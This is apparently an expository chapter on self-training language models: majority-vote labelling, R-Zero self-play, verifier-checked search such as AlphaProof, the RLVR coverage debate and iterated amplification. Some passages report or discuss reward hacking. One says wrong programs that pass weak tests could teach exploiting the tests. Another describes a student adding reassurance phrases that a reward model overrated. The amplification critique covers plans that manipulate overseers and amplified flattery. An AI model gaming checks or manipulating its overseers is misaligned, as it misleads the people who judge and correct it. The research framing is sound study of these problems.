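The outside answers helped on MATH but made little difference on GSM8K. DeepSeek-V3 got 91% of the GSM8K questions right, so its answers could do little to improve students that were already close to 89%. Timing usually mattered little, although Llama scored 2.2 points higher on MATH when the outside answers came at the start rather than in the eighth pass.

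This seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that true answers helped much more in the second stage. One difference is that once Sun and colleagues introduced an outside answer, they kept using it for the rest of training. When Qi and colleagues gave the true answers first, the model's own labels replaced them in the next stage and may have undone some of the benefit.

### Models that invent their own problems

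A fixed set of questions may become too easy as the student improves. In self-play, a model can write new questions that match the student's level. *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the proposer, invents mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, learns to answer them.

The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

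1 − 2|p − 1/2| − (size of the question's group / size of the batch),

or zero if this is negative. The groups contain questions with similar wording, so the last term discourages repetition. Before this penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.2 if nine agree and 0 if all ten agree. The reason for aiming at half is that the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), is highest there, which should give the solver most to learn.

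The proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree and uses the majority answer as the label. The solver trains on these labels for 15 steps, and then the next round begins.

However, p measures agreement among the solver's answers, not whether they are correct. An ambiguous question gets the full reward if the answers split evenly between two readings, while a clear question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten gets little.

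Huang and colleagues report these results for Qwen3-4B-Base, with scores averaged over seven mathematics tests. A label counts as right if it matches the answer given by Gemini, another language model.

| Round | Average test score | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. In a separate check against GPT-4o's answers, label accuracy was higher but still fell, from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The questions were getting harder, since the first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

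Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving in the third round, when fewer than half were. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round than with separate models, and it got worse after the first round, perhaps because a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

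In this comparison, R-Zero at its best averaged 49.9% on the seven tests, close to the 50.6% from training on human-labelled problems. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human labels scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human labels alone, and also did better than mixing the two. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that self-made labels work well as preparation for training on true answers.

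But some of R-Zero's 6.5-point gain may come from how researchers test the original model. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 46.2% for the same Qwen model before training and 49.1% for R-Zero at its peak, a gain of only 2.9 points.

### Why the invented problems get worse

Li, Huang and colleagues traced the decline to worsening questions. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, to check 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over the five rounds, as more questions had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. Filtering by agreement lowered the final figure to 27.6%, presumably because it discards clear questions that the solver answers consistently.

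To test whether invalid questions hurt training, they trained the solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then repeated the training with those 507 repaired. The solver's average score was 46.5% with the original questions, about the same as before training, and 49.9% with the repaired ones.

The questions also became repetitive. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of new questions equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. R-Zero's penalty for repetition misses this because it only compares the wording of questions within one batch. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the penalty had split the most common type of problem into 22 groups, so it penalised each version only lightly.

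R-Diverse, one of several proposed remedies, stores earlier questions and compares the programs that would solve them. After five rounds it had reached 52.6% and was still improving, while R-Zero had fallen back to 42.9%, almost where it started.

R-Quest, the method in *Questioning the Questions*, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. The proposer then loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses reject its question, and gets no reward if a copy of the original model finds the same type of problem among eight others from the batch. In Li, Huang and colleagues' tests, the best scores over five rounds were 51.6% for R-Quest, 49.8% for R-Diverse and 49.1% for R-Zero. After ten rounds, R-Quest was at 51.9%, only 0.3 points above its five-round best, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6%, more than 11 points below the original model.

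Both remedies also bring in outside information. R-Quest uses labels from GPT-5.6-Sol to train its solver to recognise invalid questions, and R-Diverse uses a separate 7-billion-parameter model to write the programs it compares. *DARC* (2026) takes its outside information from documents. A copy of the solver votes on the label with access to the source document, and the student has to answer without it.

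Another approach is to stop training before accuracy declines. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's are to predict. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, this measure of new material reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. Their rule stops training once the measure stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. The rule requires no true answers, but it detects novelty rather than correctness, so training could continue on nonsense as long as the nonsense was new.

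Extra compute can also produce labels that are worse than the model's direct answers. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver. Some of its labels assume that an answer is better if the solver splits the task into parts and solves each separately. The solver could not reliably solve the parts at first, so these answers won only 21% of comparisons with direct answers in the first round, and fewer than half in each of the first three rounds, according to an independent evaluator.

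Voting's weakness is especially clear on questions about video. For 7,420 sets of eight responses, *Tempo-Zero* (2026) compared the majority answer with a label computed by a program. The majority was wrong in 52.5% of the sets, and in 14.8% of the sets all eight responses gave the same wrong answer.

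## What changes when a program checks what the search finds?

R-Zero's labels got worse because its only test of an answer was whether the model's other answers agreed with it. A compiler, test suite or proof checker can reject an answer even if the model gives it every time. Developers can use such a program to check results in expert iteration, as the rules of the game did in Hex. The model attempts each problem many times or searches through possible solutions, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The improved model then tries the problems again, including those it failed.

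He et al. found that their voting runs nearly always got worse in the end, but they also found preliminary evidence that training keeps improving when the reward comes from a task that is easier to check than to solve.

### Where early versions levelled off

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used this loop in *STaR* (2022) to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason in words. Their checker compared the model's final answer with the known one. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. On the school math problems of GSM8K, it levelled off at 10.7% and had found usable reasoning for fewer than 30% of the training problems.

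In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a simpler version, ReST-EM, to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. They kept at most ten passing solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Scores on the training problems rose with every round, but most of the improvement on new competition mathematics problems came in the first round, and the second round made results on new programming problems worse.

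### What a label costs

With both methods, the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve some of the time. If each attempt passes with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one passing answer. That is 10 attempts when p is 10% and a million when p is one in a million.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why p falls so quickly on long problems. A solution fails if any of its steps fails, so if the steps succeed independently, their probabilities multiply. The table applies this to two success rates:

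| Steps in the solution | Attempts per label at 30% per step | Attempts per label at 70% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 37 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 412 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 35 |

Training on easier problems can therefore make hard ones solvable in fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in invented algebras, such as adding numbers written in a cipher, and tested them on expressions with two to five operations. The original models had failed some of these test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

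Checking each step separately also reduces the number of attempts needed. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, finding five steps one at a time takes about 17 attempts at a step, compared with 412 attempts at a whole solution. This requires a checker that can recognise a step that helps reach the solution, which is harder than recognising a valid one. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof, rejects invalid steps, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

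Step-by-step verdicts from Lean can still improve training. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compared them with rewards for finished proofs only. On MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 2.5 percentage points with the step rewards and by 1.2 points without them.

### AlphaProof

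AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's training method and writes its proofs in Lean. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes an early version, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* in 2025.

People have written too few formal proofs to train such a system well. The developers therefore trained a version of the language model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into formal statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced 80 million statements.

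For each statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof. It proposes possible steps, and Lean checks whether each one is valid and determines what remains to be proved. When Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the language model more likely to produce the steps in that proof. If several attempts at a problem fail, the system searches more on that problem.

AlphaProof can still learn from badly translated problems because it searches for disproofs as well as proofs. If the translator leaves out a condition and the statement becomes false, AlphaProof can prove that it is false, and Lean can check that proof too. The system then learns from a different problem than the one the developers intended, but the label is still correct.

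When a problem is too hard even for a long search, AlphaProof generates variants of it and trains on them together with the original until it finds a full solution. Rute (2024), who relayed an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on a forum for Lean users, gives examples such as proving the statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. A variant with a larger p can produce labels when the original cannot, and training on those labels may raise p on the original.

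This method and the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues are both called test-time reinforcement learning. Here, though, the reward depends on Lean's check instead of a vote, so a mistake gets no reward even if many attempts make it.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

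People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation there would have meant proving the wrong theorem, whereas one mistranslation among 80 million training problems does little harm.

AlphaProof achieved this result with a very large compute budget, which included training on the contest problems themselves. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the model can do quickly. Rute raises a similar doubt about another system, DeepSeek-Prover. If a system repeatedly attempts the test problems during training, its final score partly reflects that earlier search.

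Other provers have adopted parts of the method. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the open system Kimina-Prover also has a version that trains on the problem it is trying to solve, and some newer provers replace explicit tree search with long reasoning by the model.

### Tasks that running code can label

AlphaProof started from a million problems written by people. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a language model invent its own tasks and used a computer to label them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. This gives three kinds of task:

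- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output
- write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs

The computer checks each answer by running code or comparing outputs. It also discards invented programs that crash or give different results when run again. The model's reward for inventing a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. R-Zero's proposer had a similar incentive to find tasks of medium difficulty, but its labels were majority votes. Here, the correct output comes from running the program, so it is right even if most of the model's attempts to predict it are wrong.

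After this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the gain came in mathematics, although the training contained no mathematics problems. Part of the gain may reflect better-formatted answers, as in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. The method is limited to tasks that short, repeatable programs can express, and a task with a correct label may still not be worth learning.

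### The dispute over coverage

Researchers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, and they disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems. In the best-known negative result, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the coverage of models before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

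Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test.

In contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while training with the program-checked rewards they studied only makes existing ones more likely.

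The training may have been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of ProRL's developers, later tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. The first version stayed ahead of the base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested.

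On two puzzles, training raised accuracy in one attempt but not coverage, the share of questions solved at least once in many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, while coverage with 1,024 attempts was 40% for the base model and 30% for the trained one.

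Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in total coverage can hide new abilities. A model whose true success rate on a problem is one in eight is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and reduce its chances of solving other problems. In their experiments, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two mathematics tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

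Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. In ordinary training, a model usually learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but Chen and colleagues gave each failure a reward of −1. This made the sampled wrong answers less likely and other answers, some of them right, more likely.

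Their finished method also trains a little on problems with few successes. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the change was between 0 and 0.4 points. These results are better than the declines from ordinary training, but they are weak evidence of a large expansion in what the model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also recommends concentrating on below-average answers, and finds that this largely preserved the base model's variety.

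Outside help has produced larger gains. The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used a teacher's solutions to only 20 problems in each of three rounds, and it raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training raised the pass@256 of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, from 94.5% to 96.9% on GSM8K. This is an expansion by Yue and colleagues' measure, but Bangera and Gupta interpret it as sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. They also found that reasoning mistakes became no easier to detect from the model's internal activity. On a wider set of mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues found that a model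 of the same family and size gained the ability to solve 83 problems and lost the ability to solve 104.

The five-step problem in the table above shows why the number of attempts matters. At 30% per step, the model would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, so the problem would usually appear unsolvable in a test of that size. With 1,000 attempts, the model would solve it at least once 91% of the time. Raising the success rate to 70% per step would therefore usually look like a new ability in the 128-attempt test, but like an improvement in the reliability of an existing ability in the 1,000-attempt test.

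Either way, the improvement is useful to a developer who wants labels. With eight attempts per problem, it raises the chance of getting a label from 2% to 77%. The model can then train on a problem that previously took too much compute to label, and perhaps move on to a harder one. The loss of coverage also matters to this developer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that extra attempts are most valuable on problems the model solves only occasionally. If training removes those rare solutions, the next round of search has fewer correct answers to find.

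### When the checker is wrong

A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a wrong program can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, about 80-fold, and pass rates fell by up to 29%.

Weak tests do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a test suite accepts every right program and 2% of wrong ones:

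| Chance that an attempt is right | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 97% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

A checker that is very reliable when the model is often right becomes nearly useless when the model is almost always wrong. More search does not help, because it finds correct programs and incorrect ones that pass the tests in the same proportion. Training on the accepted programs could then teach the model to exploit the tests.

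Checking only the final answer has a similar weakness, because bad reasoning can reach a right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that this can keep a poor starting model from learning the right method. If faulty reasoning succeeds some of the time and the model rarely chooses the right method, the right method may not earn enough extra reward for training to favor it. Training then makes the faulty reasoning more likely.

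A checker can also be too strict. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the output, the base model's scores rose on every test. Some of the apparent gains from short training may therefore come from learning to format answers the way the checker requires.

Lean avoids most of these problems because it checks the whole proof. But the formal statement being proved may not be what a person meant. For example, Lean defines division by zero as zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers also gives zero. A translation that doesn't account for such conventions can make a hard problem trivial or false.

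### Votes weighted by running code

Many questions have no complete checker, but a program can still test part of an answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model translates the calculations in each response into Python, which a computer then runs. A response gets extra votes if the result matches its final answer. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in Zuo and colleagues' method.

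With the best setting, a response that passes the check counts as five votes and any other response as one. Suppose the check passes half of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. In 100 responses to the 40/45/15 question from the first section, the right answer would get 120 votes on average (20 × 5 + 20) and the leading wrong answer would get 90, so the label would now usually be right even though the check is unreliable.

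These are the percentages of single attempts that were right on AIME 2024 after training:

| Model | Plain majority vote | Model writes its own checks | Separate coding model writes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

The separate coding model had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved less than 2% of the AIME problems, so it probably taught the student little mathematics. About half of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain came from running the code. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3% when the coding model judged responses without running any code.

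The checks were right only about three quarters of the time. Discarding every response that failed worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed, because discarding also removed right answers. With an even weaker coding model of 0.5 billion parameters, the labels became less stable than those from plain majority voting.

Weighted voting also worked on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, like those that Qi and colleagues used. A model translated each puzzle and proposed solution into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 tested whether the formulas were consistent. Training on plain majority votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on the weighted votes raised it to 78.5%. Z3 applies the rules of logic reliably, but the label can still be wrong if the model mistranslates the puzzle.

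## Does the method work where only judgment can grade the answer?

No program can check whether a plan for a city's transit system is good, and a single expert might not be able to judge the whole plan either. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks like this. It works much like expert iteration, except that a person working with many copies of the current model replaces the search.

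Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use transit planning as an example. The loop has four steps:

1. A person receives a hard question, such as which of two designs is better, and splits it into subquestions about costs, usefulness and risks.
2. A separate copy of the model answers each subquestion.
3. The person weighs these answers and uses them to answer the original question.
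4. The model learns to give the final answer directly, without the subquestions.

The model's first answers are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help, and the model learns those. It can then help with slightly harder questions, and so on. Suppose the person always asks two subquestions and the model learns perfectly. After one round, the model does the work of one person. After two rounds it does the work of three, because the labels came from a person and two copies of the model, and after n rounds it does the work of 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds it would do the work of about a million people, even though the person only ever splits one question and combines two answers.

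Splitting a task among copies of the model can help even if it is inefficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, their answer is still a better label than the model's own. But OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the person must be able to do the smallest pieces of the task and recognise how to break down larger ones.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

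Christiano himself compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post that was republished on the forum LessWrong in 2019. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the result of a slow search, which makes the next search stronger. In iterated amplification, the model learns to predict the result of a slow process of consultation. Both end at a fixed point, where the slow process no longer changes the fast answer.

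Christiano hoped that such a process could avoid a common problem with reinforcement learning, the need for a reward that captures what people want. If each step makes the model more capable without changing what it is trying to do, nobody has to specify that reward. He thought that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might be such a step, but that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not be.

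The comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails on the feature that mattered most in Go, which is that every game eventually has a winner. Charlie Steiner, a reader of the post, observed that this is true even if both players move at random, and that it keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for running experiments.

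Iterated amplification has its own anchor, since a person answers the smallest questions without consulting a model. But a person's answer to a small question is little evidence that the answer to a large one is right. Reaching a fixed point doesn't guarantee correctness either. Samuel's formula that counts the squares on a checkers board is a fixed point, because lookahead never changes its score, but that score can't distinguish good positions from bad ones.

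### Five tasks with exact rules

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems that a program can solve, so they could check the model's answers. They replaced the person with a short algorithm that could split each question. A second model learned to imitate this algorithm and did most of the splitting.

| Question | How the algorithm splits it | Times the algorithm was needed |
|---|---|---|
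| Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Find where it is after half of them, then repeat from there | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the values of the other two | 6,000 |
| What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| What label does the tree containing this point have? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
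| How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step of the route and measure from there | 24,000 |

In the shuffle task, the algorithm can look up what one shuffle does, so it can work out two or three shuffles without the model's help. Once the model has learned those answers, the algorithm can use the model to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen. The largest questions in the experiment, with 32 to 63 shuffles, are five levels above a single shuffle.

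With iterated amplification, the model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification used about twice as much compute per question because the model also had to produce its own labels.

Accuracy fell slightly with each level. The model was always less accurate than the labeller it copied, and the labeller was less accurate on harder questions because it needed several right answers from the model. In the shuffling task, if copying added a 1% error at each level and both subanswers had to be right, the model would be right 99% of the time for two or three shuffles, 97% for four to seven, and 73% for 32 to 63. With a copying error of 0.1%, it would be right 97% of the time for 32 to 63 shuffles.

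For the network task, the labeller could also find a better route than the one the model preferred, much as a tree search can find a better move. It took the model's suggestion for the first step and a second candidate, which was either another answer from the model or a random neighbouring point. It rejected any candidate that was not a neighbour. If both were neighbours, it kept the one that was closer by the model's distance estimates.

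These experiments show that the loop can be stable when the labels never include a right answer to the whole question. But the labels still contained a lot of reliable outside information. The method for splitting questions was correct, and whenever the algorithm looked up a single fact, such as whether two points were neighbours, it received the true answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

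### Summarising books from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a version of the method that included people. Reading a novel to grade one summary takes many hours, and they estimated that each label collected this way would cost over 50 times as much as one collected with their approach.

A program cut each book into short sections. OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, so that it could follow the story.

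People wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared pairs of the model's summaries. The researchers first trained the model on the examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicted people's preferences. At the higher levels, the people comparing summaries read only the model's summaries from the level below, not the original text.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

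Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the individual steps, as you would expect if mistakes build up. If each level kept an important detail 80% of the time, only 51% of such details would remain after three levels.

The labels could not correct these losses because Wu and colleagues told the people comparing summaries to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. If a lower summary left out the murderer's motive, a higher summary that also left it out could still get full marks. Other people noticed the losses only because they had read the books.

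Training on the higher levels did not help much. A model trained only on the first group of sections and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to their choice of training order, and that each round of training changed the summaries that the higher levels received.

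They also left out the last step of Christiano's proposal, which here would have been training a model to go straight from a book to its summary, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. The experiment is good evidence that a model's work on small parts can help people supervise a larger task, but without that step it doesn't test whether the whole loop can be repeated many times.

### Tasks that may not split

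The books also show how splitting a task can fail even if every part gets a reasonable answer. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage.

Giving the model more of the chapter would fix this case. The problem is harder to fix in a mystery where a seemingly trivial detail matters 200 pages later, or in a story where resentment builds slowly and no single incident is important enough to reach a chapter summary. The person combining the summaries cannot ask about a pattern if nothing in them suggests it exists.

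Some problems may also require one mind to develop and use a new concept. People who know only arithmetic and work for one day each might never invent calculus, however well they divide the work. They could follow written instructions that amount to a calculus program, but none of them would understand what the group was doing or be able to judge whether it was a good idea.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the copies have some advantages over a human team. They can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be split into parallel parts, and they have no office politics or conflicting interests. The trained model also doesn't have to split the task the way the person does, and may learn to treat it as a whole. But it still needs labels that are better than its own answers, and those have to come from splitting the task.

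### Errors over many rounds

Small losses in each round can add up to a large one. If each round preserves 99% of what matters, the losses are independent, and nothing repairs them, about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) remains after 50 rounds.

Suppose each round damages 1% of what is still sound, but the person and the model's copies also notice and fix a tenth of the existing damage. The sound share then settles at about 91% instead of continuing to fall. That level depends on the rate of repair relative to the rate of damage. In Go, the results of finished games provided much of the repair.

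Voting can also reduce the damage. If three copies each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and 50 rounds would leave 98.5%. But *Universality and security amplification* describes a case where voting fails. If a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the work, it would persuade all ten copies that saw it. Similarly, more votes made the wrong label more certain in the 40/45/15 question.

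### Skill and aim

A model can lose skill, or it can start pursuing something other than what its users want. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, illustrates the difference with two Go programs. One tries to win but plays badly. The other gives high values to some arbitrary pattern of stones and is good at finding ways to produce it.

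AlphaGo Zero can briefly behave like the second program when its network overrates a bad position, but later positions and results correct the mistake. Search therefore improves both skill and aim, while copying the search into the network loses a little of both. Mennen concludes that the copying can be imperfect as long as the next round of amplification would correct any problems it causes.

Ofer and Wei Dai, two readers of Christiano's post, disagreed with him more about the training step than about amplification. Ofer thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the proposal, because ordinary supervised learning doesn't guarantee anything about what a model is trying to do. Wei Dai pointed to Christiano's own suggestions, such as searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and examining its internal workings.

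Ofer replied that restricting training to methods people can trust would probably make the resulting systems much weaker than their competitors. Suppose OpenAI needed a certain number of years to build a generally capable AI by any means. Ofer gave only a 5% chance that it could build a safe one with iterated amplification in twice that many years, and a 30% chance in ten times as many. These were guesses about a narrow version of the proposal, trained only with supervised learning. Ofer still considered the approach perhaps the most promising available, but expected governments would also have to act.

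Wei Dai also expected some loss of capability, because a developer who wants both safety and efficiency will usually get less efficiency than one who wants only efficiency. Wei Dai added that if early research failed, nobody could tell whether safe and competitive AI was too hard, the approach was wrong, or the researchers had started too early. Christiano put the chance that things would be fine without any coordination at about 50%. Wei Dai asked what "fine" covered, but the discussion did not resolve that question.

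*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that a model's aim cannot simply carry over from one round to the next, because its tasks change. A spam filter that can only sort messages may be harmless, but that is little evidence of how it would behave if it could also send them. Each round gives the model harder tasks and more ways to carry them out, so good behaviour in the last round is only indirect evidence about the next. Wei Dai made a related argument about learning to accept correction in small pieces. Someone who sees only a small piece may lack the context to tell whether it is harmful. That argument won $5,000 in a contest for criticisms of the proposal, according to *Prize for probable problems*.

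The same critique describes how a person's choices could gradually reward manipulation. Suppose the person reads several proposed plans and accepts the first one that seems good, and training then favours the accepted plans. If the person accepts 60% of sound plans and 80% of persuasive but bad ones, each round multiplies the odds of a bad plan by 4/3. If 10% of plans were bad at the start, 32% would be bad after five rounds and 66% after ten. Looking harder for manipulation helps only if being honest is easier than appearing honest.

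A person can also reach a bad decision by relying on a model's summaries and predictions, even if every statement in them is true. A reader of the critique replied that the proposal does not require the model to learn all of a person's values, only to be helpful and keep the person in control. That goal might tolerate more mistakes, but the reader acknowledged that it could be just as hard to learn.

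In *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, researchers gave a model a trait, such as flattering its users, and then repeatedly trained it to prefer its latest responses to those of the original model. The trait grew stronger over the rounds, but the growth almost disappeared when they restarted from the original model in each round. This suggests that a developer could limit this drift by restarting, although the labels would still come from the latest model and could contain its mistakes.

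### Judges that reason or vote

A simpler way to use extra compute is to have a model judge whole answers, letting it reason first or judge each answer several times. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example with models far weaker than today's. People wrote a list of principles about avoiding harm. The model compared two responses using one of these principles, and its preference became a label for training the next model. People still labeled responses for helpfulness.

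In one version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, even in unclear cases. Bai and colleagues kept the probabilities in the labels between 40% and 60%, because the student gave more extreme responses without this limit. People who compared the finished models found that the reasoned labels had made the student slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. With too much training, the student began to add stock phrases of reassurance to its answers, which the reward model rated higher than people did.

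In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek later trained a judge that could use more compute by grading the same responses repeatedly. In each run, the judge writes principles suited to the question, criticises the responses and scores them from 1 to 10. The researchers ran it up to 32 times and added up the scores. This averages out poor judgments and allows finer distinctions, since two answers that both get an 8 in one run can have different totals after 32. The judge became more accurate with more runs, and improved further when a second model filtered out poor judgments.

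But these tests measured how well the judge ranked a fixed set of answers. A student changes its answers to suit the judge, and may find types of answers that the judge overrates. A small calculation shows why a better judge can help the student and still leave much of this problem unsolved.

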